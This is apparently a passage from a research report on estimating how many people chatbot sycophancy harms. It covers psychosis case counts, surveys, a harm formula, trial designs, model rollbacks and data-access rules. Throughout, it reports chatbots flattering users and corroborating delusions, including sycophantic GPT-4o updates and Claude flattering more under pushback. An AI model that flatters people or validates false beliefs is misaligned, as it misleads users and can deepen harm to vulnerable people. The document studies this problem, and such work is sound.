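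Of the 28 patients labelled with AI psychosis, 61% were in their first psychotic episode, a significantly larger share than in the other two groups. People in a first episode may be more vulnerable to a chatbot, but they may also be younger and use chatbots more. The raters classed the chatbot as an "amplifier" of an existing problem in 64% of cases. The notes can contain signs of this, but a rater who chooses "amplifier" is assuming that the chatbot made a difference.

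Most of the 28 cases date from after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, which the study describes as more sycophantic. This timing is weak evidence that GPT-4o contributed to them, because more than half of the study period came after the release and chatbot use grew throughout the period.

In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), John Torous, who co-wrote the classification that the Vanderbilt raters used, says that what clinics and emergency departments are seeing "seems very different" from the press accounts. Neither source gives a representative sample of users, because clinics see patients who seek or are brought to treatment and reporters hear from people with a story to tell.

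### Asking users and their friends

A random survey of the population would avoid this selection. Moore and colleagues cite nationally representative surveys in which 16% of US adults said they had used AI for companionship and 24% for mental health. An estimated 8% of UK adults use AI for emotional purposes every week. Many people are therefore exposed to any risk there is, but the surveys measured only use and can't show how many people were harmed.

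Even survey estimates of use are inconsistent. In one survey of US teenagers, 52% said they regularly used AI for companionship. In another, 42% said that they or someone they knew had an AI companion. The second figure should be higher because the question also covers people the teenagers knew, so the surveys must have used different definitions of companionship.

Measuring harm with a survey question would be even harder. If chatbots caused psychosis in one adult in 10,000 each year, a survey of 10,000 adults would include about one such person, who might be too ill to answer or might not believe anything was wrong. If 1% of the others wrongly answered yes because they misread the question or were joking, they would add about 100 false cases.

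Online discussion is plentiful but even less suitable for measuring rates. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, searched the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT with 73 keywords related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from the second half of 2025, written by 54,014 users. By their keyword counts, about 9.5% of the discussion expressed serious concern about sycophancy, 1.4% was about addiction, and 0.26% of users worried that sycophancy inflates people's sense of their own importance.

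Noshin and colleagues say these counts don't measure true prevalence. They started from posts about flattery, so the percentages don't apply to everyone who uses ChatGPT, and many of the comments are worries about other people. The forum also over-represents users who notice flattery. Some had detected it by proposing deliberately bad business ideas or by asking another chatbot the same question. People who believe the flattery have less reason to complain, and most students in the coding experiment by Bo and colleagues failed to notice it. The study by Noshin and colleagues is more useful for showing that reactions vary. Some people found the praise merely irritating, while others who were isolated or dealing with trauma valued it.

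The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander tried to get round the rarity problem by asking people about their friends. In Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, he describes a 2025 survey of his blog's readers, who did not know the subject in advance. He asked whether they, their family, their co-workers or any of their 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis. The 4,156 respondents reported 77 cases. Alexander assumed that each respondent was answering for about 150 people:

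77 / (4,156 × 150) ≈ 1 in 8,000

He rounded this to 1 in 10,000 and treated it as a yearly rate, because chatbots had been popular for only about a year. This is his loose estimate. For the strict one, he sorted the 60 cases that were described clearly enough and seemed relevant:

| What the respondent reported | Cases |
|---|---|
| A psychotic illness before the chatbot | 19 |
| No earlier psychosis, but major risk factors such as drug use | 19 |
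| No known risk factors, and odd new beliefs short of psychosis | 16 |
| No known risk factors, and apparently full psychosis | 6 |

Only the last row counts towards the strict estimate. It contains a tenth of the cases, which gives a rate of 1 in 100,000 people a year. Because that is only six cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 230,000 through chance alone.

Alexander tested the method by also asking how many people in the same circle were identical twins or were called Michael. The answers implied rates of 0.3% for twins and 1.2% for Michaels, close to the known rates of 0.4% and 1.3%. This supports the assumption of 150 people per circle, but it doesn't show that respondents can recognise psychosis, which is harder to identify than a friend's name. A friend may hide a delusion, and someone who has just read about AI psychosis may mistake a friend's new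 interest in crystals for it. Alexander's readers are also richer, more educated and keener on AI than most people, and he can't tell which way that shifts the result. He offers the figures only as an order of magnitude.

The strict estimate does not reliably separate the people whom chatbots truly harmed from the doubtful cases. It leaves out someone with bipolar disorder who had been stable for years, though a chatbot could do its worst damage to such a person. It may also include people who were about to fall ill anyway, or whose earlier problems their friends never knew about.

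### Support groups, newspapers and courts

A single well-documented case can prove that something happens and suggest what to look for elsewhere. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who became psychotic for the first time in connection with a chatbot. According to PsyPost's *Harrowing case report details a psychotic resurrection delusion*, she was a 26-year-old medical professional who understood how the technology worked, so that knowledge is evidently not complete protection. But she had depression, anxiety and ADHD, took stimulants, and had a family history of mental health problems, so we can't tell from the report how much the chatbot contributed.

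Counts of such cases do not give a rate. A support group grows when a newspaper mentions it, and reporters then find more cases through its members. The counts also overlap. One person could appear in four collections by joining the Human Line Project, talking to a reporter, donating a chat log and giving an interview.

Some collections of cases include items that aren't cases. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review of psychiatric risks from chatbots, numbers its 35 items as cases, but "Case 34" is a 2005 experiment on people's relationships with computers. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a public monitor of AI incidents, which logged the Danish records study as an incident. The entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), says that chatbot use "directly led" to worse mental health and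 suicides, although the Danish researchers had warned that their notes were not evidence of causation. A tally of the monitor's entries would count a study of 38 possible cases as one confirmed event.

Lawsuits start with an allegation, and whether one is filed depends on the law, the money at stake and whether the family found the chats. In November 2025, two legal organisations filed seven suits against OpenAI that included claims of dependency, delusions and suicide. The number of suits does not measure how many people were injured. But a trial can produce evidence that researchers seldom get, such as complete logs, the version of the model that wrote each reply, and internal company messages. A court might then decide whether a chatbot contributed to a particular death, although the question may stay open if the parties settle first.

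### When the illness came first

All these records can make a chatbot appear to have caused harm when it didn't. A person who is becoming psychotic may sleep less, withdraw from friends and spend the night typing to a chatbot. The record will show heavy use followed by a breakdown even if the chatbot did nothing to cause it. In an article by UCSF (2026), the psychiatrist Karthik Sarma calls this a "chicken and egg" problem and says heavy chatbot use could be a symptom.

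The content of a delusion also doesn't show whether a chatbot caused it. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* points out that people with psychosis have built the technology of their day into their delusions for over a century, so someone who would once have heard messages in the radio may now find them in ChatGPT.

Coincidence could produce a fair number of apparent cases of AI psychosis. Suppose that each year 30 in 100,000 adults develop psychosis for the first time for reasons unrelated to chatbots, and that a tenth of them happen to be heavy chatbot users. Three in 100,000 adults would then look like cases even though no chatbot had harmed them. That is three times Alexander's strict estimate.

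A chatbot might still worsen an illness it did not cause. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old man whose doctors diagnosed psychosis and started medication. Six weeks later he had improved little and was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. This later use could not have started his illness, but it might have slowed his recovery. Alexander suggests that chatbot use and delusions can also reinforce each other. A chatbot encourages a strange idea, the excitement keeps the person awake, and lack of sleep makes them more prone to delusions and more likely to go back to the chatbot.

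Comparing dated chat logs with medical records would help to separate these possibilities. Researchers at UCSF and Stanford are attempting this, and in MDLinx's *AI-induced psychosis*, Sarma says he hopes to find signs in the logs that predict a crisis. If a user's messages were already disordered before the chatbot began to agree with them, the chatbot probably did not start the illness. If the user asked ordinary questions for weeks and the chatbot introduced the strange idea, it looks more responsible for the illness.

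Timing is limited evidence that a chatbot caused a breakdown. Awesome Capital (2025), a blog, reposted an account of patients seen by a psychiatrist named Sakata. According to the account, several got worse within days of sustained chatbot use, whereas a first psychosis often develops over months. But some of the patients had also lost a job or used alcohol or stimulants, and poor sleep was common. Any of these could speed up a breakdown.

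Recovery could also provide evidence of the chatbot's role. Alexander compares AI psychosis to folie à deux, a rare condition in which one person absorbs another's delusion and usually recovers once the two are separated. If a patient lost a delusion after giving up the chatbot, with no medication or other change, the chatbot had probably been sustaining it. But a hospital may take away the phone, restore sleep and start an antipsychotic on the same day, which makes it hard to tell which change helped.

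The most convincing evidence would come from changes in the chatbot that users did not choose. OpenAI rolled out a sycophantic update to GPT-4o over about two days and withdrew it a few days later, and the timing did not depend on who was falling ill. Researchers could check whether psychiatric admissions rose during or just after that week, but they would need far more data than one Danish region can supply. With about 1.4 million inhabitants and an assumed 30 first episodes per 100,000 people a year, the region would have five or six in five days, and a 10% rise would add about half a case. A developer could learn more by comparing users it had randomly assigned to different versions of a model, if it could link them to their health records with their consent.

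Researchers could also run a trial that reduces flattery for people at risk of psychosis. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, suggests exploring with patients plans to restrict their access to chatbots while they are acutely ill. Clinics could offer such a plan to a random half of their patients and compare relapse rates. If the plan cut the rate from 30% to 25%, the trial would need about 1,250 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This trial would test the effect of chatbot access in general. To test the effect of flattery, clinics would have to let both groups keep a chatbot and make one group's less agreeable.

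## From separate findings to an estimate of people harmed

Clinics and support groups see people who have come to harm but not the many users who haven't, so their counts don't produce a rate. Another approach starts with all of a chatbot's users and works forward to the harm:

H = U · e · (p₁ − p₀) · s

H is the number of people who suffer lasting harm from flattering answers in a given period. U is the number of users, and e is the share of them who get a flattering answer about a decision that matters. p₁ is the chance that such a person then makes a bad decision, and p₀ is the chance that they would have made one after a candid answer. s is the share of those bad decisions that do lasting damage.

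Subtracting the people who would have acted anyway limits the count to harm the chatbot caused. Suppose a chatbot praises 1,000 people's poor plans for a café, and 400 of them go ahead. If 300 would have gone ahead even after frank criticism, the praise accounts for only 100 cafés. If a fifth of those 100 leave the owner deep in debt, the praise has harmed 20 people.

### Two terms with figures and two without

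Companies publish U, at least roughly. ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026.

The best source for e is Anthropic's guidance study. Users asked for personal guidance in about 6% of Claude conversations, and Claude was sycophantic in 9% of those, so roughly 0.5% of all conversations contained flattery about a personal decision. Because the sample was limited to unique users, this is also roughly the share of users Claude would be found to have flattered if one conversation from each were checked. The share flattered at least once over a whole year must be higher. Some of the flattered users had good plans anyway.

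Nobody has published a figure for p₁ − p₀ in real use. The nearest evidence comes from *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In the study, 2,302 people from a representative UK sample talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed such a problem said they had followed the advice. They followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice. Even among people who rated their problem as very severe, 62% followed it.

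The 75.6% is not p₁, because most of the advice was presumably sensible, but it does suggest a rough ceiling for the difference. If people followed a chatbot's advice 75.6% of the time whatever it told them, a bad plan would go ahead in 75.6% of cases after encouragement and 24.4% after discouragement, a gap of about 51 percentage points. The real gap is probably much smaller, since someone who badly wants to open a café will accept encouragement more readily than a warning. The gap could even be negative if candid answers put off enough people whose plans were good.

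The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues gives some reason to think the gap is above zero. Its discussion topics involved questionable plans, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People who talked to the flattering chatbot reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than people who talked to the neutral or challenging one. The researchers also asked participants what they had done on the advice. A future trial that also recorded how those actions turned out would come close to measuring the missing term.

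There is no figure for s either. To estimate it, researchers would have to follow people for months or years after a decision. Harms range from a quarrel with a sister that may heal in a month to a bankruptcy that stays on record for years, so the estimate would also depend on what researchers counted as lasting.

### A worked estimate

Sharma and colleagues use 100 million conversations a day as a conservative figure for a large chatbot. If 0.53% of them contain flattery about a personal decision, as in Claude's traffic, that makes 530,000 flattering answers. The number of people harmed then depends on the two unknown terms:

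| Rise in bad decisions after flattery | 0.1% do lasting damage | 1% do | 10% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 5 | 53 | 530 |
| 10 percentage points | 53 | 530 | 5,300 |
| 50 percentage points | 265 | 2,650 | 26,500 |

The largest estimate is 5,000 times the smallest, and the published evidence doesn't clearly rule out any of them. Over a year, they would range from about 1,900 to 9.7 million harmful decisions. The upper figure is hard to believe for a single product. But divorces and debts are so common that even several hundred thousand extra cases, spread across the world, might not be noticeable in any national statistic.

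Sharma and colleagues found visible signs that a user had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of Claude conversations, or 48,000 in 100 million. Starting from this figure is a shortcut, because it already combines exposure with its apparent effect, so there is no need to guess p₁. But p₀ still has to be estimated, because some of those users would have held the belief anyway, and the figure covers beliefs rather than lasting damage.

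Filling the formula with averages from different groups of people can also give a badly wrong answer. Suppose 99% of users are fairly robust. A chatbot flatters 0.4% of them about a decision, flattery raises their chance of deciding badly by 1 percentage point, and 1% of bad decisions do lasting damage. For the other 1% of users, who are fragile, the figures are 10%, 20 points and 10%. Among 100 million users, about 2,040 people would come to harm, nearly all of them fragile. Multiplying the averages for the whole population would give only 64.

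Experiments on paid volunteers measure the average effect of flattery on those volunteers. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that flattery had stronger effects on people with weaker social ties, which is mildly reassuring, but their sample probably included very few people in a crisis. Researchers need to measure the effect of flattery among the people who actually receive it.

### From conversations to people

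The table counts harmful decisions, and one person could make several. The step from conversations to people can change an estimate as much as the unknown terms do. Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of Claude conversations. Suppose someone has 500 conversations a year, or about ten a week. If every conversation carried the same independent risk, the chance of at least one severe conversation in the year would be:

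1 − (1 − 0.00076)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 32%

The risk is not the same for everyone, though. A programmer who asks only about code may never have such a conversation, while someone who believes his neighbours are spying on him may have one every night. Either way, the average is 0.38 severe conversations per user per year. What changes is the number of people who share them:

| Severe conversations per affected user in a year | Share of users affected |
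|---|---|
| 1.2 (independent risk) | 32% |
| 5 | 7.6% |
| 10 | 3.8% |
| 50 | 0.76% |
| All 500 | 0.076% |

The same rate per conversation could therefore mean that the problem affects almost a third of users or fewer than one in a thousand. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation in isolation, so their data can't narrow this range.

OpenAI has published the shares of messages and of users flagged in a single week, which give some indication of how much the signals cluster in the same users. Signs of unusually strong emotional attachment appeared in 0.03% of messages and among 0.15% of users. If the average user sends 20 messages a week, each flagged user accounts for about four flagged messages. For possible psychosis or mania, the figure is about three. So the signals cluster even within a week. OpenAI could find out how much they cluster over a year just by counting the distinct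 users it flagged in twelve months.

The best evidence of clustering comes from *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that tracked about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Classifiers looked for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or ChatGPT calling someone by a pet name. Most users almost never triggered most of the classifiers, while the top tenth triggered them regularly and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. These cues are not signs of sycophancy or delusion, but if severe distortion follows a similar pattern, the true share of users who experience it is far below 32%.

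Classifier errors have the opposite effect, because false alarms mostly involve different people. If half of the 0.076% were false alarms, they would wrongly flag about 17% of people who have 500 conversations a year. A company that counted everyone it had ever flagged would therefore overestimate how many people are affected, unless it required several flags per person or had people check a sample of the flags.

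Clustering also affects the other terms in the formula. If one person has 50 severe conversations, instead of 50 people having one each, e falls, but that person probably faces a much higher risk than someone who had only one. Nobody has measured how risk grows with repetition, so fewer people exposed doesn't necessarily mean less harm.

### Linking chats to how people fare

To fill in the missing terms, researchers have to connect what a chatbot told someone with what happened to that person later. Phang and colleagues did this in two ways.

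Software made about 36 million classifications of more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and attached the labels to internal user IDs, without anyone reading the chats. OpenAI linked the same IDs to 4,076 responses from a pop-up survey. Respondents who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend also showed more emotional cues in their conversations. But only about 400 respondents chatted mainly in English, the only language the classifiers covered, and all respondents had chosen to take part. Heavy users may also have become attached because of something else in their lives, such as a bereavement, that OpenAI couldn't see.

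The researchers therefore also ran a four-week randomised trial, which *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports in full. Participants used special ChatGPT accounts for at least five minutes a day. They were randomly assigned to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, practical topics or anything they liked. By the end, participants were on average less lonely but socialised less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so both changes might have happened anyway.

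Phang and colleagues also report that voice users fared better than text users when the analysis held time spent constant. That adjustment loses part of the benefit of randomisation, because the assigned version can affect how long people use the chatbot. People who talk to a dull voice for an hour a day may differ from people who talk to an engaging one for just as long, even though the voices were assigned at random.

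The trial recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. Each finisher received $100, so the payments alone came to about $98,000. Because 61% of recruits dropped out, the results may not hold for people like them.

Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of their participants until the follow-up. Advice on a personal problem left people feeling slightly worse immediately afterwards than a chat about hobbies did. By the follow-up the difference had gone, even though three-quarters of the people given personal advice said they had followed it. Since 59.5% of the hobby group also reported following advice, only 16 percentage points of that figure can be credited to the personal conversations. The trial relied on what people said they had done, and some may have exaggerated to please the researchers.

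Averages can hide individual harm, so the researchers also counted people whose depression or anxiety scores got markedly worse. Around 6% to 8% of people in every group got markedly worse, including in the group that had discussed hobbies. If a company surveyed its users after they sought advice but had no comparison group, it would find thousands who got worse and might attribute every case to the chatbot.

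The comparison was too small to exclude a modest harm. If the nine groups were equal in size, about 250 people discussed hobbies, and the trial could have missed a rise of three percentage points. To detect a rise from 7% to 8% reliably, a trial would need about 11,000 people in each of two groups. At $100 a person, that would cost $2.2 million, which a large AI company could afford far more easily than a university.

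A safety filter also limited what the trial could find, because it blocked potentially harmful replies before participants saw them. The researchers judged that 0.09% of all replies were potentially harmful, and that without the filter 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one. The trial therefore gives a useful estimate of how often GPT-4o produced such replies, but it can't show how they affect people. Ethics boards are unlikely to let researchers run the trial without the filter.

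The trial did not vary sycophancy, but a program rated it in the transcripts. The overall rating was not clearly linked to whether people followed the advice. In a later exploratory analysis, people followed advice more often when the chatbot had flattered them or they had sought validation. The direction of cause is uncertain, because people already determined to act may also ask for more approval.

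Measuring harm requires following people up, not just asking how they feel straight after a chat. In a month-long experiment, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that a chatbot that sought a relationship with the user lifted people's mood by about 2.5 percentage points more than one that avoided it. The lift faded with repeated chats, and people's psychological and social health didn't improve.

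### Randomising the model itself

A developer could measure p₁ − p₀ directly by randomly assigning half of the people who ask for guidance to a more candid version of its model, then asking everyone a month later what they had decided and whether they regretted it. A second survey after a year would help estimate s.

The main difficulty is that the two models would behave alike in most conversations, which dilutes any difference in outcomes. Suppose the ordinary model flatters people in 9% of guidance conversations and the candid one in 4.5%. The two groups would differ in only one conversation in 22. Even if flattery raised the chance of a bad decision by 10 percentage points, the groups' rates of bad decisions would differ by only 0.45 points. If about 20% of people decide badly anyway, the study would need about 124,000 completed surveys from each group to detect that difference. If the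 study covered only relationship questions, and the candid model cut flattery from 25% to 12.5%, about 16,000 per group would be enough.

Large developers could collect these numbers. Anthropic has already surveyed 81,000 Claude users about the economics of AI, and it suggests using its interviewing tool to follow up with people after they receive guidance. Without randomisation, though, such interviews would have the same weakness as the OpenAI–MIT survey. Claude flatters people more often when they push back, and people who push back may be more likely to go ahead with their plans whatever Claude says.

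Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about and opt in to any experiment on their emotional well-being. Companies routinely test versions of their models on users, as OpenAI did in April 2025, but it would be hard to justify deliberately giving someone a more flattering model to see whether it harms their marriage. A staged release avoids much of this problem. A company with a more candid model ready can release it over several weeks and choose at random who gets it first, while the others keep the model they already had. Users would still need to consent to the surveys, and those who regret a decision may be more or less willing than others to answer.

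### When a company changes the model for everyone

Researchers outside the companies can't assign users to different models, but they can study what happens when a model is launched or retired. Because users don't choose those dates, this gives better evidence than comparing people who chose to use a chatbot with people who didn't.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) used a weaker alternative, difference-in-differences. It compared how the posts of companion-app users changed after they started using the apps with how other people's posts changed over the same period. This removes the effect of anything that affects both groups equally, such as a national crisis, but not the effect of whatever led people to start using the apps when they did. For example, people may download a companion app just after a break-up, which would have made their posts sadder even without the app.

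In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compiled 30 cases on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company shut down, restricted or altered an AI that people used for company. For each case, they used earlier Reddit posts, and other series of posts to account for wider trends, to project what users would have written if nothing had changed. They then compared this projection with what users did write. Expressions of anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts and grief rose immediately after the changes. Several kinds of distress rose more where the change cut off more of the relationship, or where the company gave users less help with the transition.

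The selection of cases makes the average increase look larger than it would across all changes. Do and colleagues included a change only if users lost access completely or there was a documented negative reaction to it. This was a reasonable way to leave out trivial updates, but it guaranteed that many of the cases involved upset users. Distress in forum posts also doesn't show how many people are distressed. If unhappy users post ten times a day while contented ones stay silent, distress on the forum rises even if few people feel it.

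Retiring a sycophantic chatbot is a complicated test of whether its sycophancy harmed users, because losing the chatbot can also hurt them. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. If GPT-4o's flattery had been harming people, they should have fared better afterwards. But *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) documents that some users mourned GPT-4o as a dead friend, and one regretted not having had the chance to say goodbye. In the weeks after the switch, this grief would partly offset any benefit from the end of the flattery, and a researcher would see only the net effect.

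According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), the backlash led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o temporarily for paying users. Researchers could therefore compare how paying and free users fared before the switch, after it, and once paying users had GPT-4o back. Paying users may already have been more attached to GPT-4o, but comparing each group with its own past would make that difference matter less.

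An age limit allows a cleaner comparison. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that minors would lose access to open-ended chat by late November (Do et al.). People just under 18 are much like those just over it, except that they lost access. If the two groups' well-being had moved together until November and then diverged, the ban would be the likely cause. But only the company knows who used the app, and some teenagers will have lied about their age. The comparison would also measure only the effect of access to open-ended chat as a whole, and only for people around 18.

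Comparing rates before and after a rollback requires more care. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) records that in June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, because it was producing more content flags. When a company reverses a change because a warning rate is unusually high, the rate will often fall afterwards, partly because unusually high rates tend to return to normal anyway. Publicity can also affect the data. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 went viral, and reading about it may have led users to write more complaints and try more absurd prompts.

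### Links to health records

Surveys miss people who are too ill or too sure of their beliefs to answer, whereas medical records include anyone who reaches a doctor. The OpenAI–MIT study has already shown how to do half of what linking these records to chatbot use would require, since it attached automated labels to user ID numbers without keeping the text of the chats. A developer could send only those labels and their dates to an independent body, and a health service could send the same people's diagnoses. The body would match the two and give researchers the data without names or transcripts.

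The obstacle is again the number of participants needed. Suppose 30 in 100,000 people develop psychosis for the first time in a year, and half of a large group get a model that doubles their risk. A study would need about 78,000 people in each half to detect the doubling, and about 5.5 million in each half to detect a 10% increase. Only a developer with hundreds of millions of users and the cooperation of several countries' health services could run the larger study.

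Such a link could have revealed whether first episodes of psychosis rose during the April 2025 update. At the same rate, ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would have had about 2,050 first episodes in any five days. A 10% rise would have added 205, more than twice the usual random variation of about 90 in either direction. In practice, the rise would be harder to detect because doctors often diagnose psychosis weeks or months after it begins.

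Every person in the study would have to consent, which can bias the result. If people whom a chatbot has drawn into a delusion are half as likely as everyone else to agree, perhaps because they suspect the researchers of spying, the study will count only about half as many cases as it should. Asking people when they open an account, before anything has gone wrong, would reduce this bias, but it would also mean asking millions of healthy people to share their medical history with strangers for the sake of a few. A leak would expose both their chatbot conversations and their medical records, a serious risk even if the data carry no names.

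### Who could obtain the data

Developers hold most of the records needed to estimate how many people chatbots harm, and they have little to gain from publishing a high estimate. Governments have begun to demand some of this information, but none of their main measures requires an estimate of harm.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they measure, test and monitor the negative effects of companion chatbots, particularly on children and teenagers. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies must send their answers to the FTC, but it has no duty to publish a report. Its similar study of social media and video companies began with orders in December 2020 and led to a public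 report in September 2024. On that timetable, a report on chatbots would appear in 2029.

California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, took effect in January 2026. From 1 July 2027, operators must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. Each report must state how many times the operator referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year and describe how it detects and responds to suicidal thoughts. Operators must also use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts.

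These reports will provide a regular public count of referrals, not people. The count will rise if a company gets better at noticing distress, so a careful company could look worse than a negligent one. The reports don't have to cover flattery, delusions or what happened to anyone after the referral.

The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further on access by letting approved researchers request unpublished data from very large online platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can use the data to study risks that include serious harm to physical and mental well-being. The detailed rules have applied since 29 October 2025. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure.

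These rules apply to a service only after the European Commission designates it, and ChatGPT had not been designated when they took effect. By then, OpenAI had reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature, well above the threshold. Designating only the search feature might not give researchers access to data on ordinary conversations, such as those about a user's marriage. If researchers did get that access, they could ask how many distinct users a classifier had flagged over a year and how many times it had flagged each one. The answers would show where the real share of users falls between 0.076% and 32%.
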